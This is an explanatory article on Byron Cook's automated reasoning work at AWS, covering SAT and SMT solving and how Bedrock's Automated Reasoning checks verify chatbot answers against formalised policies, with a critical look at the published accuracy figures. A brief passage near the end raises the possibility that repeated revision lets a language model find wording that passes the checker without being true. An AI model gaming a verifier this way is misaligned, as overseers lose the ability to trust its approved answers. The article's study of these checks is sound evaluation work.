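# Byron Cook on automated reasoning as a way to check what AI says and does

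## Who is Byron Cook, and why does he want AI checked by mathematical proof?

Byron Cook is a computer scientist who specialises in automated reasoning, which means using algorithms to find and check proofs in formal logic. He is a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, where he founded the Automated Reasoning Group. He is also a professor at University College London and a part-time program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He estimates that only about 3,000 people in the world specialise in his field. For most of his career, the field served chip designers, aircraft makers and others for whom a mistake was very expensive.

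Chatbots created a new use for automated reasoning. Their language models produce fluent text with no guarantee that it is true, including plausible but false statements called hallucinations. Cook said in ITWeb Brainstorm's *The science of being certain* (2025) that he had long struggled to explain his work to people outside technology, until they saw for themselves computers giving wrong answers. He now argues that people will trust AI in consequential work only if software uses logical proof to check the AI's answers and actions against written rules.

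### How a finite proof covers infinitely many cases

A proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which must follow one of a small set of accepted rules. One such rule, modus ponens, allows "B" to be concluded from "if A then B" and "A". Because the steps work on symbols rather than particular numbers or objects, a short proof can cover infinitely many cases. Cook gave the AWS security blog the example of Euclid's proof that the Pythagorean theorem holds for every right-angled triangle.

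Proof can check some software far faster than testing every input. Cook's 2021 primer for Amazon Science, *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning*, starts with a one-line program that checks whether x + y equals y + x for two whole numbers. On a typical machine, each number can take about 4.3 billion values, which makes some 18 quintillion pairs. Cook wrote a loop to test them all and gave up after 48 hours. At 430 million pairs a second, the run would have taken more than 1,360 years. The algebraic proof takes one step, rewriting x + y as y + x, which an automated reasoning tool does in milliseconds.

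Many of the tools in Cook's work turn a question into one about satisfiability. A formula built from true-or-false variables is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Take a company with two rules about requests for its data. Every permitted request comes from the office network or carries a security token, and every request from the office network carries a token. With n for "comes from the office network" and t for "carries a token", the rules become:

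- n or t
- (not n) or t

A solver searches for values that make both lines true. Setting t to true works whatever n is, so the solver has found a satisfying assignment. To check whether a permitted request can ever lack a token, the solver adds "not t" to the list, which makes t false. Then n must be true to satisfy "n or t". But if n is true, "(not n) or t" requires t to be true as well, and t can't be both true and false. No assignment satisfies all three lines, which proves that every permitted request carries a token. The method is the same for larger rulebooks. To prove that a statement follows from some rules, the solver searches for a case where the rules are true and the statement is false. If there is none, the statement follows.

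Two variables give four combinations, which a person could try by hand, but 500 variables give 2^500, a number with 151 digits. Cook writes in the 2025 Amazon Science essay *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* that all the computers in the world, running since the beginning of time, would not have come close to trying them all. Satisfiability (SAT) solvers can often solve such problems quickly because every forced value, like n in the example, eliminates a huge block of combinations.

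An SMT solver extends the method to numbers and other kinds of data. If a zoning code requires any house over 15 feet tall to be at least five feet from the boundary, an SMT solver can prove that any plan with a 20-foot-tall house three feet from the boundary violates the code. AWS uses one such solver, cvc5, for about a billion checks a day, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

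### Hard problems and undecidable ones

Satisfiability is decidable, which means that some procedure always ends with the right yes or no. Trying every possible assignment is one such procedure, though it can take an extremely long time. The problem is also NP-complete. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and a method that did could be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

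A problem is undecidable if no procedure can always finish with the right answer. The famous example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Cook's primer explains why it is undecidable. If a checker always gave the right answer, someone could write a program h that runs the checker on h itself, then loops forever if the answer is "yes, it stops" and stops if the answer is "no". Either answer would be wrong, so a checker that never errs must sometimes fail to answer.

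That theorem, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, rules out a tool that works for all programs. It leaves open how many of the programs people actually write a tool might handle. For example, a program might keep subtracting y from x for as long as x is larger than y. A tool can prove that this loop must end if y is positive, because x shrinks on every pass. It can also prove that the loop runs forever if x is 5 and y is 0.

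### From Windows drivers to Amazon's cloud

Cook built his reputation in that opening. While at Microsoft, he shared a car to work with a developer of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Cook told the podcast Software Engineering Daily in April 2026 that he noticed how often the developer said one thing should "eventually" follow another, and recognised the halting problem in that word. The problem mattered in practice for device drivers, the programs that run keyboards, video cards and network hardware. By his account, drivers caused 85% of operating system crashes in the early 2000s.

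His tool, Terminator, generated a candidate proof that a driver's loops would end, tested it, and used each failure to improve the next attempt. It found many bugs that could freeze a computer. Cook said drivers suited the method because they were fairly small, with around 60 loops and simple data structures. Turing's theorem meant that the tool could not accept every program, always answer and always be right, so Cook gave up on always answering. The tool only had to answer often enough to be useful. He later took the same approach to models of genetic regulation, where he thought an answer 95% of the time was within reach. He applies the same reasoning to chatbots, accepting "don't know" but not a confident mistake.

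Cook moved to AWS in 2014, looking for the place with "the biggest blast radius" for his research. The phrase comes from *The Hallucination Slayer* (Pavlus, 2025), a Fast Company profile that the automation vendor Kognitos reposted as *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*. Cook listed the top 20 security concerns, picked the four or five that his methods might help with, and hired a few friends.

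Two of those concerns were access policies, which state who may reach which data and under what conditions, and virtual networks, which determine what can connect to what. In *The Great Security Update*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cook recalled that customers loved the flexibility of both but could not tell whether they had set them up correctly. His group built tools that check this by proof, including IAM Access Analyzer for policies and VPC Reachability Analyzer for networks. The group deliberately limited these tools to decidable problems, and the tools usually finish in under 20 seconds.

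To reason about policies, the group had to write down exactly what the policy language means. Customers then raised the awkward question of how they could know that AWS itself applied their policies according to that definition. In response, the group proved that the policy interpreter, the code that decides whether to allow each request, follows the definition. AWS calls the interpreter more than a billion times a second, and every call benefits from the proof. The interpreter is ordinary working code, unlike cvc5, whose billion daily runs are searches for proofs. When Cook tells this story, he puts audible quotation marks around "correctness", because the proof shows only that the interpreter agrees with the definition.

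The work also uncovered faults that people had missed, including, Pavlus reports, a vulnerability in the AWS service that safeguards customers' encryption keys. James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, told him that some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. These are insiders' accounts, but they concern specific bugs, and the discoveries won over sceptical colleagues. Financial firms such as Goldman Sachs and Bridgewater liked the guarantees too. When ChatGPT arrived, they wanted to use generative AI without giving up trust, the "one small thing" that Cook says they had got used to.

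### The case for proof

Cook has a commercial interest in the kind of checking he recommends, because AWS sells it. He told an audience at Columbia University that formal reasoning had "added many zeros to the checks" companies write to AWS (Young, 2026, *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI*).

Cook's argument begins with the claim that lack of trust often keeps AI out of production. He made it in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, an interview on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's Werner Vogels. For example, people might not trust an AI agent, a system that acts as well as answers, to move money in and out of their bank accounts, or a chatbot to give zoning advice. Law and health care raise similar worries. His evidence is mostly what customers tell him. Pavlus adds a forecast from the research firm Gartner that companies will drop over 40% of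 AI agent projects within two years because of "inadequate risk controls". A vendor's conversations and an analyst's forecast make the claim plausible, but they don't show how much of the hesitation comes from distrust. Pavlus also cites an MIT study in which 95% of businesses saw no meaningful return from their AI pilots, but a pilot can fail that way even if everybody trusts the AI.

Cook thinks that having a person read everything AI produces breaks down at scale. Someone whose whole job is to read the code a thousand agents write for them will miss things, and gets little benefit from the agents. Cook cites no measurements of reviewers' error rates, but if a human must approve every item, the system can go no faster than the human reads. Organisations also rely on what Cook calls socio-technical mechanisms, meaning people placed at certain points in a process to check or decide. Those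 people behave partly because they fear losing their jobs or going to jail, and agents don't have that fear.

Sean Falconer, who interviewed Cook for Software Engineering Daily, objected that this might only shift the work, since somebody now has to foresee every way an agent could get into trouble and write it down. Cook largely agrees. People must still decide what to allow, and he thinks that is a good thing. But he says one formula can describe an infinite set of acceptable and unacceptable actions, and software can then pick out the borderline cases and show them to a committee before anything runs. People would then review a few dozen cases instead of every output indefinitely, though this helps only if the software picks the most informative cases.

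All this assumes questions with right and wrong answers. Cook's examples are questions about written rules, such as whether an employee qualifies under the Family and Medical Leave Act, whether a two-family building in New York needs sprinklers, or whether a payment violates a tax strategy. But he acknowledges that written rules are often less definite than they look. In the 2025 Amazon Science essay he points to British copyright law, which ties protection to an author's own intellectual creation but also protects works that no human created. Rules also change; the US government revises its travel allowances every year. Even for a plain requirement such as "all data at rest is encrypted", a team has to settle what counts as encryption and as rest. Cook says he has spent much of his career on shuttle buses between office buildings, trying to get teams to agree on such things.

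So a proof can settle a question only after people have decided what the rule is. Cook thinks writing rules in logic is worthwhile partly because a person who dislikes a result can then point to the exact rule that produced it and argue for changing it. Discretion is harder to write into the rules. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, worried that perfect enforcement would remove the small exceptions that keep institutions humane, such as leave for a long-serving employee who doesn't quite qualify. Cook answered that the rules can include a last resort, which is in effect to ask Steve. That works when somebody has planned for an exception, but it offers little to a person whose situation nobody imagined. A fallback broad enough to cover such cases would make Steve the bottleneck again.

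If the rules are settled, a language model can generate answers freely while a separate tool checks whether the logical rules permit them. Cook (2025), in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, a commentary for Fortune, calls hallucination the "greatest asset" of language models because it is how they link distant concepts, but a curse where the truth matters. He therefore does not want to train the inventiveness out of the model. AWS sells a version of this checking tool for chatbots under the name Automated Reasoning checks. If the tool cannot prove an answer either right or wrong, it reports that. If it can, the proof can serve as a record for others to check. Cook told Nihill, in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, that a travel or banking chatbot could provide such a record with each booking or decision.

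Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, such as language models, with logic-based tools. The language models also make the logic tools easier to use. Cook said in Runtime's *Old meets new* (2025) that these tools were always powerful but miserable to use, and that a company had to find "five genius PhDs" to look after them. A language model can now translate between ordinary language and logic for people who know no logic. Cook also told Runtime that his approach uses orders of magnitude less energy and money. That is believable for the logical deduction alone, which doesn't need banks of graphics processors, but a chatbot with a checker attached still has to run the language model.

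Cook hopes proof will be useful well beyond banking. A family in Portland, Oregon, for example, might want to build a small house in the backyard for an ageing relative. How close it can be to the property line depends on the building's height, among other things, so the family would be wise to hire an architect who knows Portland's rules. Insurance policies and employee benefits are similarly complicated, and people with money pay experts to help with them. A chatbot could give everyone that help at almost no cost, but nobody will start building on the advice of a system that might have made up the rule. Cook told Pavlus that if the answers were backed by proof, an hour with an app could replace months of effort. He leaves open whether cities and insurers would publish their rules in logic, or stand by a version written by somebody else.

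In the interview with Vogels, Cook concludes that neurosymbolic AI is the "only way" to deliver the trust people need. His premises give good reasons to use proof where the rules are explicit and errors have serious consequences, but they don't show that every alternative falls short, including better models, ordinary testing and human review of the riskiest cases. Pavlus describes one competitor, PromptQL, that relies on the reasoning of leading language models instead of neurosymbolic methods, and uses those models to turn business processes into a language that people can audit. Cook's claim in Fortune is more careful and much easier to defend. He recommends logic as a practical way to deploy AI in areas that people can define precisely, and says outright that it won't solve every problem.

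### Where proof stops

Proofs rest on assumptions, as Cook acknowledges. Even x + y = y + x can fail on a real machine if the compiler or processor has a bug. One could prove the processor correct too, but that proof would rest on assumptions about physics. "You're never getting 100% assurance," he said on The Cognitive Revolution, though each proof increases it. He therefore expects people to keep testing, since a test exercises the whole machine at once, including the parts nobody has modelled. He would distrust anyone who claimed to prove that a home furnace will never break.

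Other questions have no rules to check against. Cook sees no way to write axioms for what makes a poem or a song good, and he adds that someone using AI to write poetry doesn't need this kind of trust. He finds the boundary unclear in some cases. An argument that comes down to chemistry, for example, might rest on a formal system, and then logic could be of some use.

Someone also has to decide what to prove. Cook asks listeners to imagine a magical tool that correctly answers any question about a program. Its owner could ask 5,000 questions, be satisfied with every answer, and still not have thought of the 5,001st, which would expose a serious fault.

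## How do Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answer?

Automated Reasoning checks are part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that AWS customers can attach to the language models they use. A customer uploads a document of rules, such as a staff handbook, and the software tests a chatbot's answers against it. In the profile that Kognitos reposted, Pavlus writes that Cook and his collaborators built the prototype in the summer of 2023. Nadia Labai, a scientist who worked on it with Cook, said Amazon's senior leaders "went nuts for it" when they were shown it. Amazon previewed the product in December 2024. Cook writes in Amazon Science that it launched on 6 August 2025.

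An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the design. Cook is one of the 30 people who wrote the paper, nearly all of them at AWS. Their running example is a park with these admission rules:

- Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount also pays a flat $10 processing fee.
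- Visitors can cover up to half of their final admission with credits, which are worth $1 each. Credits cost 60 cents and come in blocks of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% federal tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that it isn't.

### Turning the document into rules

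Before the chatbot answers any questions, the software turns the document into a policy model, a set of variables and logical rules. It first splits the document into short passages, because language models reason less reliably over long documents full of distractions. A language model then picks out the statements in each passage that are definite enough to formalise and writes variables and rules for them.

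Each variable has a name, a type and a description in plain language. In the park's policy model, `isLowSeason` is true or false, `feeAfterDiscount` is a decimal number, and `ageClass` takes one value from a fixed list that includes SENIOR. The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. The low-season price becomes:

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

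The arrow means "if ... then". If it is low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. The limit on credits becomes:

`(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)`

Twice the number of credits can't exceed the fee, so credits can cover at most half of it. When the language model writes something malformed, the software sends back the faulty line with the reason it failed, and the model tries again.

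Because the model handles each stretch separately, it might write `admissionFee` in one place and `entryPrice` in another. A rule about one would have no effect on the other. To prevent this, the software converts each variable's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It merges variables whose embeddings are close together and renames variables that share a name but have embeddings far apart. Then it updates the rules to match and drops exact duplicates. But similar wording is only a rough guide to meaning. In this park, for example, "fee before tax" and "fee after tax" differ by 10%.

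Policy models can get large. An and colleagues obtained 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a limit of 50,000 characters per upload, so customers have to split a 274-page document and merge the results.

The rules contain no quantifiers, the logical terms for "for every" and "there is some". An and colleagues say this is practical because people write policies for other people to read, so the documents rarely need complicated quantification. The park gives every senior a discount, but each check concerns one visitor, so the rule can be "if the visitor is a senior, the discount applies". Rules about groups are more awkward. If every passenger on a booking needs a visa, the policy model might need a single variable such as `allPassengersHaveVisas`, which a language model would have to fill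 in correctly.

Quantifiers also make a solver's work harder, and in general they make satisfiability undecidable. Even without quantifiers, the rules can still multiply one unknown number by another, which makes satisfiability undecidable for whole numbers. AWS warns customers that such arithmetic may cause a timeout.

### Having people check the rules

At this point the policy model is only a language model's interpretation of the document. Cook raised this objection on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that the point was to guard against hallucination, yet "we just used generative AI to formalize". His answer is to have people who know the subject check the rules without having to learn logic.

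An automatic check first flags variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. People can then read the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in English sentences that the software builds from fixed templates. The sentences are stiff, but using templates avoids the risk of a language model hallucinating. A reviewer who spots a mistake can describe it in ordinary English, and a language model then revises the rules.

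The reviewer can also compare the rules with the original document. AWS's February 2026 notice, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, announced links from the rules and variables to the text behind them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes an accompanying report that scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the policy model covers and how faithfully the rules represent it.

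Reading every rule is thorough but becomes difficult when hundreds of them interact, so reviewers also run tests. They can write a question and answer, state the verdict they expect, and run the test through the whole system. If the verdict is different, the fault may lie in the rules or in the translation of the test. The solver can also generate cases directly from the rules. Because it has proved what the rules imply in these cases, the rules are at fault if the reviewer disagrees with the result.

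For the park, one such case might be a senior who pays less to get in by buying credits and giving up part of the discount, which the manager may or may not have meant to allow. Cook compares the process to his earlier work, in which a logician and an expert in a field such as aerospace or railway switching went through examples and corrected the formula until they could find no more problems. Even then, he said, they could only hope they were proving the right thing.

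In June 2026, AWS automated part of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one workflow that works out what changes the policy needs to pass the customer's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions so that fewer translations are ambiguous.

### Translating the question and answer

Each time the application submits an answer for checking, a language model translates the question and answer into the policy model's variables. It separates the premises, P, which are the facts of the case, from the conclusion, C, which is what the answer claims. For the park, it produces:

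- P: the visitor is a senior, it is low season, and the visitor has $35.40 in total.
- C: the visitor can't enter.

An answer that makes several claims yields several such pairs, and the software checks each one separately.

AWS considers the variable descriptions the most important factor in getting the translation right. If the description of `tenureMonths` is just "how long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "two years" to 24, so AWS advises customers to put the conversion in the description. It also tells them that if they are certain of their rules, an unexpected verdict most likely comes from the translation, because the solver reasons correctly about whatever it receives.

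To catch mistakes, several language models translate the same text, three of them in the standard set-up. Cook likens this to an interview technique: ask for the same information in different ways and see whether the facts stay consistent. Comparing the translations word for word would be too strict, since "at least $50" and "not less than $50" mean the same thing. A solver therefore compares their meanings. The confidence score for a pair is the share of translations that support it:

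confidence = (number of translations that entail "if P then C" without entailing "not P") ÷ (total number of translations)

A translation entails a statement if the statement is true in every case where the translation is true. The condition about "not P" is necessary because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Without that condition, a translation that ruled out P would support both "if P, the visitor can enter" and "if P, the visitor can't enter".

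In the park example, all three models produce the same pair, so its confidence is 3/3. If one had produced the opposite pair, in which the visitor can enter, the original pair would score 2/3 and the opposite pair 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so the check gives no definite verdict if even one model's pair differs. Customers can lower the threshold to get more definite verdicts, but this raises the risk of wrong ones. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that his confidence grows with the number of matching attempts. That is reasonable as long as the models don't all misread the text in the same way.

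Sometimes the models disagree because the text is ambiguous. Cook imagines a benefit for employees whose contracts are for at least 20% of full-time hours. Someone who says they spend 20% of their time at work may have such a contract, or may be describing how much of their week they spend working. The application can then ask which they meant.

### The seven verdicts

In the table, M stands for the rules in the policy model, ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⊨ for "entails". The software considers the verdicts in this order:

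| Verdict | Condition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long to process | No translation or rules |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Two competing translations and a case where they differ |
| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text in the policy model's variables | The untranslated text |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the premises contradict the rules | The conflicting rules |
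| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the conclusion must be false | The rules that the answer breaks |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the conclusion must be true | The rules that prove the answer |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | One case where the answer is true and one where it is false |

Once the premises have passed the test for Impossible, the solver determines the verdict with two searches. It looks for a case that fits the rules and premises but makes the conclusion false, and for another that makes it true. The verdict is Valid if the conclusion can't be false, Invalid if it can't be true, and Satisfiable if the solver finds both cases.

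AWS's guide gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. If an employee works full-time and has been there for 18 months, "yes, you can take it" is Valid and "no, you can't" is Invalid. If the employee doesn't say whether they work full-time, both answers are Satisfiable.

The same rule grants leave to one group without denying it to anyone else. If a chatbot promises leave to someone with three months' service, the result is therefore Satisfiable, unless the policy model also contains a rule that nobody else qualifies. Most people would read that restriction into the policy without noticing. An and colleagues themselves list a very similar promise as an example of Invalid, which is correct only if the policy model includes the extra rule.

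The software tests for Impossible before Valid and Invalid because any conclusion follows from contradictory statements. Without that test, "yes" and "no" could both pass as Valid. An and colleagues found such a contradiction in a model of Ryanair's refund policy. One rule denied a refund to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted a refund to passengers whom the airline had refused to board. Both rules applied to a passenger refused boarding on a flight that operated. The language model had not treated the second rule as an exception to the first, and the Impossible verdict identified the two rules that needed repair.

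If an answer contains several claims, its overall verdict is the worst that any of them receives. AWS ranks TranslationAmbiguous as the worst, followed by Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid. Even a Valid verdict covers only the parts of the answer that the models translated.

### Is $35.40 enough?

The senior's total depends on whether they buy credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
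| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| Fee with $10 processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 in cash | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the senior is 35 cents short. Using credits reduces the discount and so raises the fee, but each credit costs only 60 cents and pays for a dollar of admission. With 15 credits, the total is about six cents under budget. With only ten, it would be about $37.54, and the senior couldn't use 20 because they would cover more than half the fee.

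The premises don't include whether the senior buys credits, so the solver finds one case where the chatbot's "no" is true and another where it is false. The verdict is therefore Satisfiable, although a person might call the answer wrong because the senior asked whether they could visit and there is a way to do it.

An and colleagues gave the same question and answer to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in February and August 2025. Both models judged the answer valid. They calculated the $35.75 correctly, then ruled out credits because the discount was smaller, without working out what the senior would pay with them. A test of one question on two models from 2025 isn't evidence about current models, but it illustrates a kind of oversight that a solver avoids, because a solver can't return Valid if any case allowed by the rules makes the answer false.

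The solver's result still depends on how the policy model encodes the park's rules. The total of $35.3375 assumes that the tax applies to what the senior spends, including the $9 for credits. If the tax applied to the whole $38.125 fee, a senior using 15 credits would need about $35.94, which is over the budget. The feedback that An and colleagues print is inconsistent about tax, giving the final admission fee before tax in one case and after tax in the other. Only someone who knows what the park intended can settle how the tax applies.

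### Using the feedback to revise an answer

Automated Reasoning checks return verdicts but don't block anything, so the customer's application has to handle the result. AWS recommends showing the user a Valid answer and keeping the supporting rules as a record. It advises against showing an Invalid one. The application can instead send the check's feedback to a language model to get a new answer.

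In the park example, the feedback contains the two cases, one where the senior buys credits and one where the senior doesn't. The model could now reply that $35.40 is enough if the senior buys 15 credits. That condition is the missing premise, so the new answer should follow from the rules when it is translated and checked again. An and colleagues give the rewriting model the source text, the question, the old answer and the feedback, and instruct it not to add its own background knowledge.

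When an answer is Invalid, the model gets the rules that the answer broke. Rewriting the answer helps less when the verdict is TranslationAmbiguous or NoTranslations, because the problem is often in the policy model. Two of its variables may overlap in meaning, or it may lack a variable that the answer needs. Someone then has to fix the policy model before a better answer can pass.

AWS researchers have also applied similar checks to the reasoning a language model writes out before answering. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic and tests whether it follows from what is already established, contradicts it, or lacks support from the source text or common sense.

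## What does the 99% figure mean, and what do the checks miss?

When AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks, it promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in catching hallucinations in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but did not describe the test behind these claims. In the main test that An and colleagues have published, the software recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, whereas most readers would take AWS's claim to mean that it recognises up to 99.

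The figure above 99% in their paper is soundness, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions in which the software approved a wrong answer. Soundness is worth knowing, but it isn't accuracy. AWS nevertheless repeated the word "accuracy" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), nine days after the first version of the paper appeared online.

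### Ten false approvals in 1,689 decisions

An and colleagues built their test from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents, where many answers hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or turning a "yes" into a "no". Language models wrote the policy models, and nobody corrected what they wrote. Because a language model's output can vary from run to run, the team checked each of the 563 question-answer pairs three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

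The results below are for the default setting, in which all three translations must agree. "Approved" means that the verdict was Valid.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong or incomplete answers | 10 | 548 |

The usual measures follow from these four numbers:

- Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.
- Precision, the share of approvals that were right, is 169/179, or 94.4%.
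- Recall, the share of correct answers approved, is 169/1,131, or 14.9%.
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 717/1,689, or about 42%.

An operator with this mix of answers would see about six false approvals per thousand requests. About one approval in 18 was wrong, so the risk of error is higher for a user looking at an approved answer. An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of daily interactions and want to know how often a request will be wrongly approved.

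A checker can raise its soundness by refusing more answers, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report recall alongside soundness. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a chatbot were right 99% of the time, a checker that approved everything would have 99% soundness. On this test, where a third of the answers were bad, the same checker would score 67% for both soundness and accuracy, well above the product's 42% accuracy.

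The one-in-18 figure also depends on the share of answers that were bad. If only a tenth had been bad and the software had made mistakes at the same rates, about one approval in 76 would have been wrong. If half had been bad, about one in nine would have been wrong. Customers therefore need some idea of how often their own chatbot errs before they can learn much from either number. The count of ten is also small, and because each pair went through the software three times, it could come from as few as four different bad answers.

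### How much of the result comes from proof?

An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same data. The simplest was an LLM judge, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) that reads the document and classifies the answer. They also tried a panel of three judges that had to agree. LINC, an earlier neurosymbolic system, translates the text into logic several times and takes a vote on a theorem prover's results. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer for inconsistencies with other answers sampled from a language model.

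| Checker | False approvals | Correct approvals | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| LLM judge, three agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
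| LLM judge, one | 35 | 400 | 97.9% | 35.4% |
| LLM judge, one with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 86.3% |

Only neurosymbolic systems passed the 99% mark that An and colleagues set, which gives Cook some support. But LINC's score is less impressive than it looks, because in 696 of the 1,689 decisions it couldn't formalise the text and gave no verdict.

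The comparison gives much less support to Cook's claim that neurosymbolic AI is the "only way" to earn the necessary trust. The panel of judges came within 1.2 percentage points of the product's soundness and approved more than twice as many correct answers. With a single translation, the product performed almost the same as a single judge, with about 8% of approvals wrong in both cases. The extra soundness came from requiring three translations to agree, which removed 17 false approvals and 148 correct ones. Nobody made the judges equally strict, so the test doesn't show how many correct answers they would approve at 99.4% soundness.

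The extracted rules were useful even without a solver. In a separate run of 1,566 decisions, An and colleagues gave the panel of judges the rules instead of the document. Soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, but recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. When AWS previewed the product, Peter van der Putten wondered in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* why companies wouldn't just give the chatbot the rules. Van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, thought the checks could be a useful extra guardrail in narrow domains with known rules, but no "silver bullet".

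The test also put the product at one disadvantage: the judges could read the original document, while the solver had to work from rules that no human had corrected. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so the results are little evidence of how well current models would judge. Better models should also translate better, as An and colleagues point out, so it isn't obvious whether the judges or the product would improve more.

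### What happens to the other answers

An and colleagues defend the low recall by comparing the consequences of the two mistakes. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a 0% interest loan, the harm is real and can spread quickly. If the software withholds approval from a correct answer, a language model can revise the answer or a support agent can take over. It is sensible for a guardrail to err on the side of withholding approval. But the software withheld approval from 89% of the answers in the main test, and sending all of those to people would recreate the bottleneck that Cook wants to remove.

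It is also unclear how carefully people would handle them. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Benjamin Livshits (2026) of Imperial College London credits the system with significant progress but argues that people must still settle many unresolved cases. He worries that programmers who accept whatever an AI tool proposes will become the weakest link. A support agent with a long queue might also accept whatever the tool proposes. So the defence works best if better rules or automatic revision can get many more correct answers approved.

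Better rules helped in a small study of Ryanair's refund policy. An and colleagues used 62 tests to compare an uncorrected policy model with one that people had vetted. Vetting eliminated both false approvals and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44. Soundness therefore rose from 96.8% to 100%, and recall from 25% to 45.5%. The vetting took several person-hours.

The 100% is based on only 18 answers that the software should have rejected. A checker that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all 18. The team had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules, and held back only about a third of the tests. The gain in recall is easier to believe, although the vetted version still failed to approve more than half of the correct answers.

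In the revision study, An and colleagues used vetted policies from six businesses and had a language model rewrite the answers that the software hadn't approved. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, for which the feedback includes two contrasting cases. Within five rounds, 69% of the Satisfiable answers became Valid, as did 83% of the Invalid ones, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations.

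Hall and Eiers (2026) also found that concrete cases helped, in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They asked a language model 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in particular situations. The solver eventually accepted 55.4% of the model's answers when the model got no feedback on rejected answers, 80.0% when it was told which requirements an answer violated, and 98.5% when it was also given a specific case where the answer failed.

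In both studies, the system that gave the feedback also marked the final answers, so a model may be learning what is true under the rules or just finding wording that passes the check. Each retry gives a bad answer another chance to pass. An and colleagues examined this by revising answers to the ConditionalQA questions for up to ten rounds and having other checkers assess the results. The soundness of the product's decisions was 89.9% according to the panel of LLM judges and 93.9% according to a checker from the FACTS Grounding benchmark.

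The lower figure, 89.9% soundness, is worse than it sounds. The product approved only 23.6% of the final answers, so that figure means the judges rejected roughly four in ten of its approvals. The judges can be wrong too, since a similar panel rejected two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test. On 14 questions that the documents don't answer, where any approval is a mistake, the product approved only one revised answer, while the other methods approved between nine and 14. Still, we can't assume that the 99% from the main test holds after repeated revision.

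Revision also takes time. An and colleagues report that one check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and AWS says the software can't check an answer until the chatbot has finished writing it. An answer that passes after three rewrites has gone through four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, not counting the time spent rewriting.

AWS's own researchers produced all these numbers except those from the dialysis experiment, which tested a different system. An and colleagues warn that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots really make. They haven't released the altered dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the main test.

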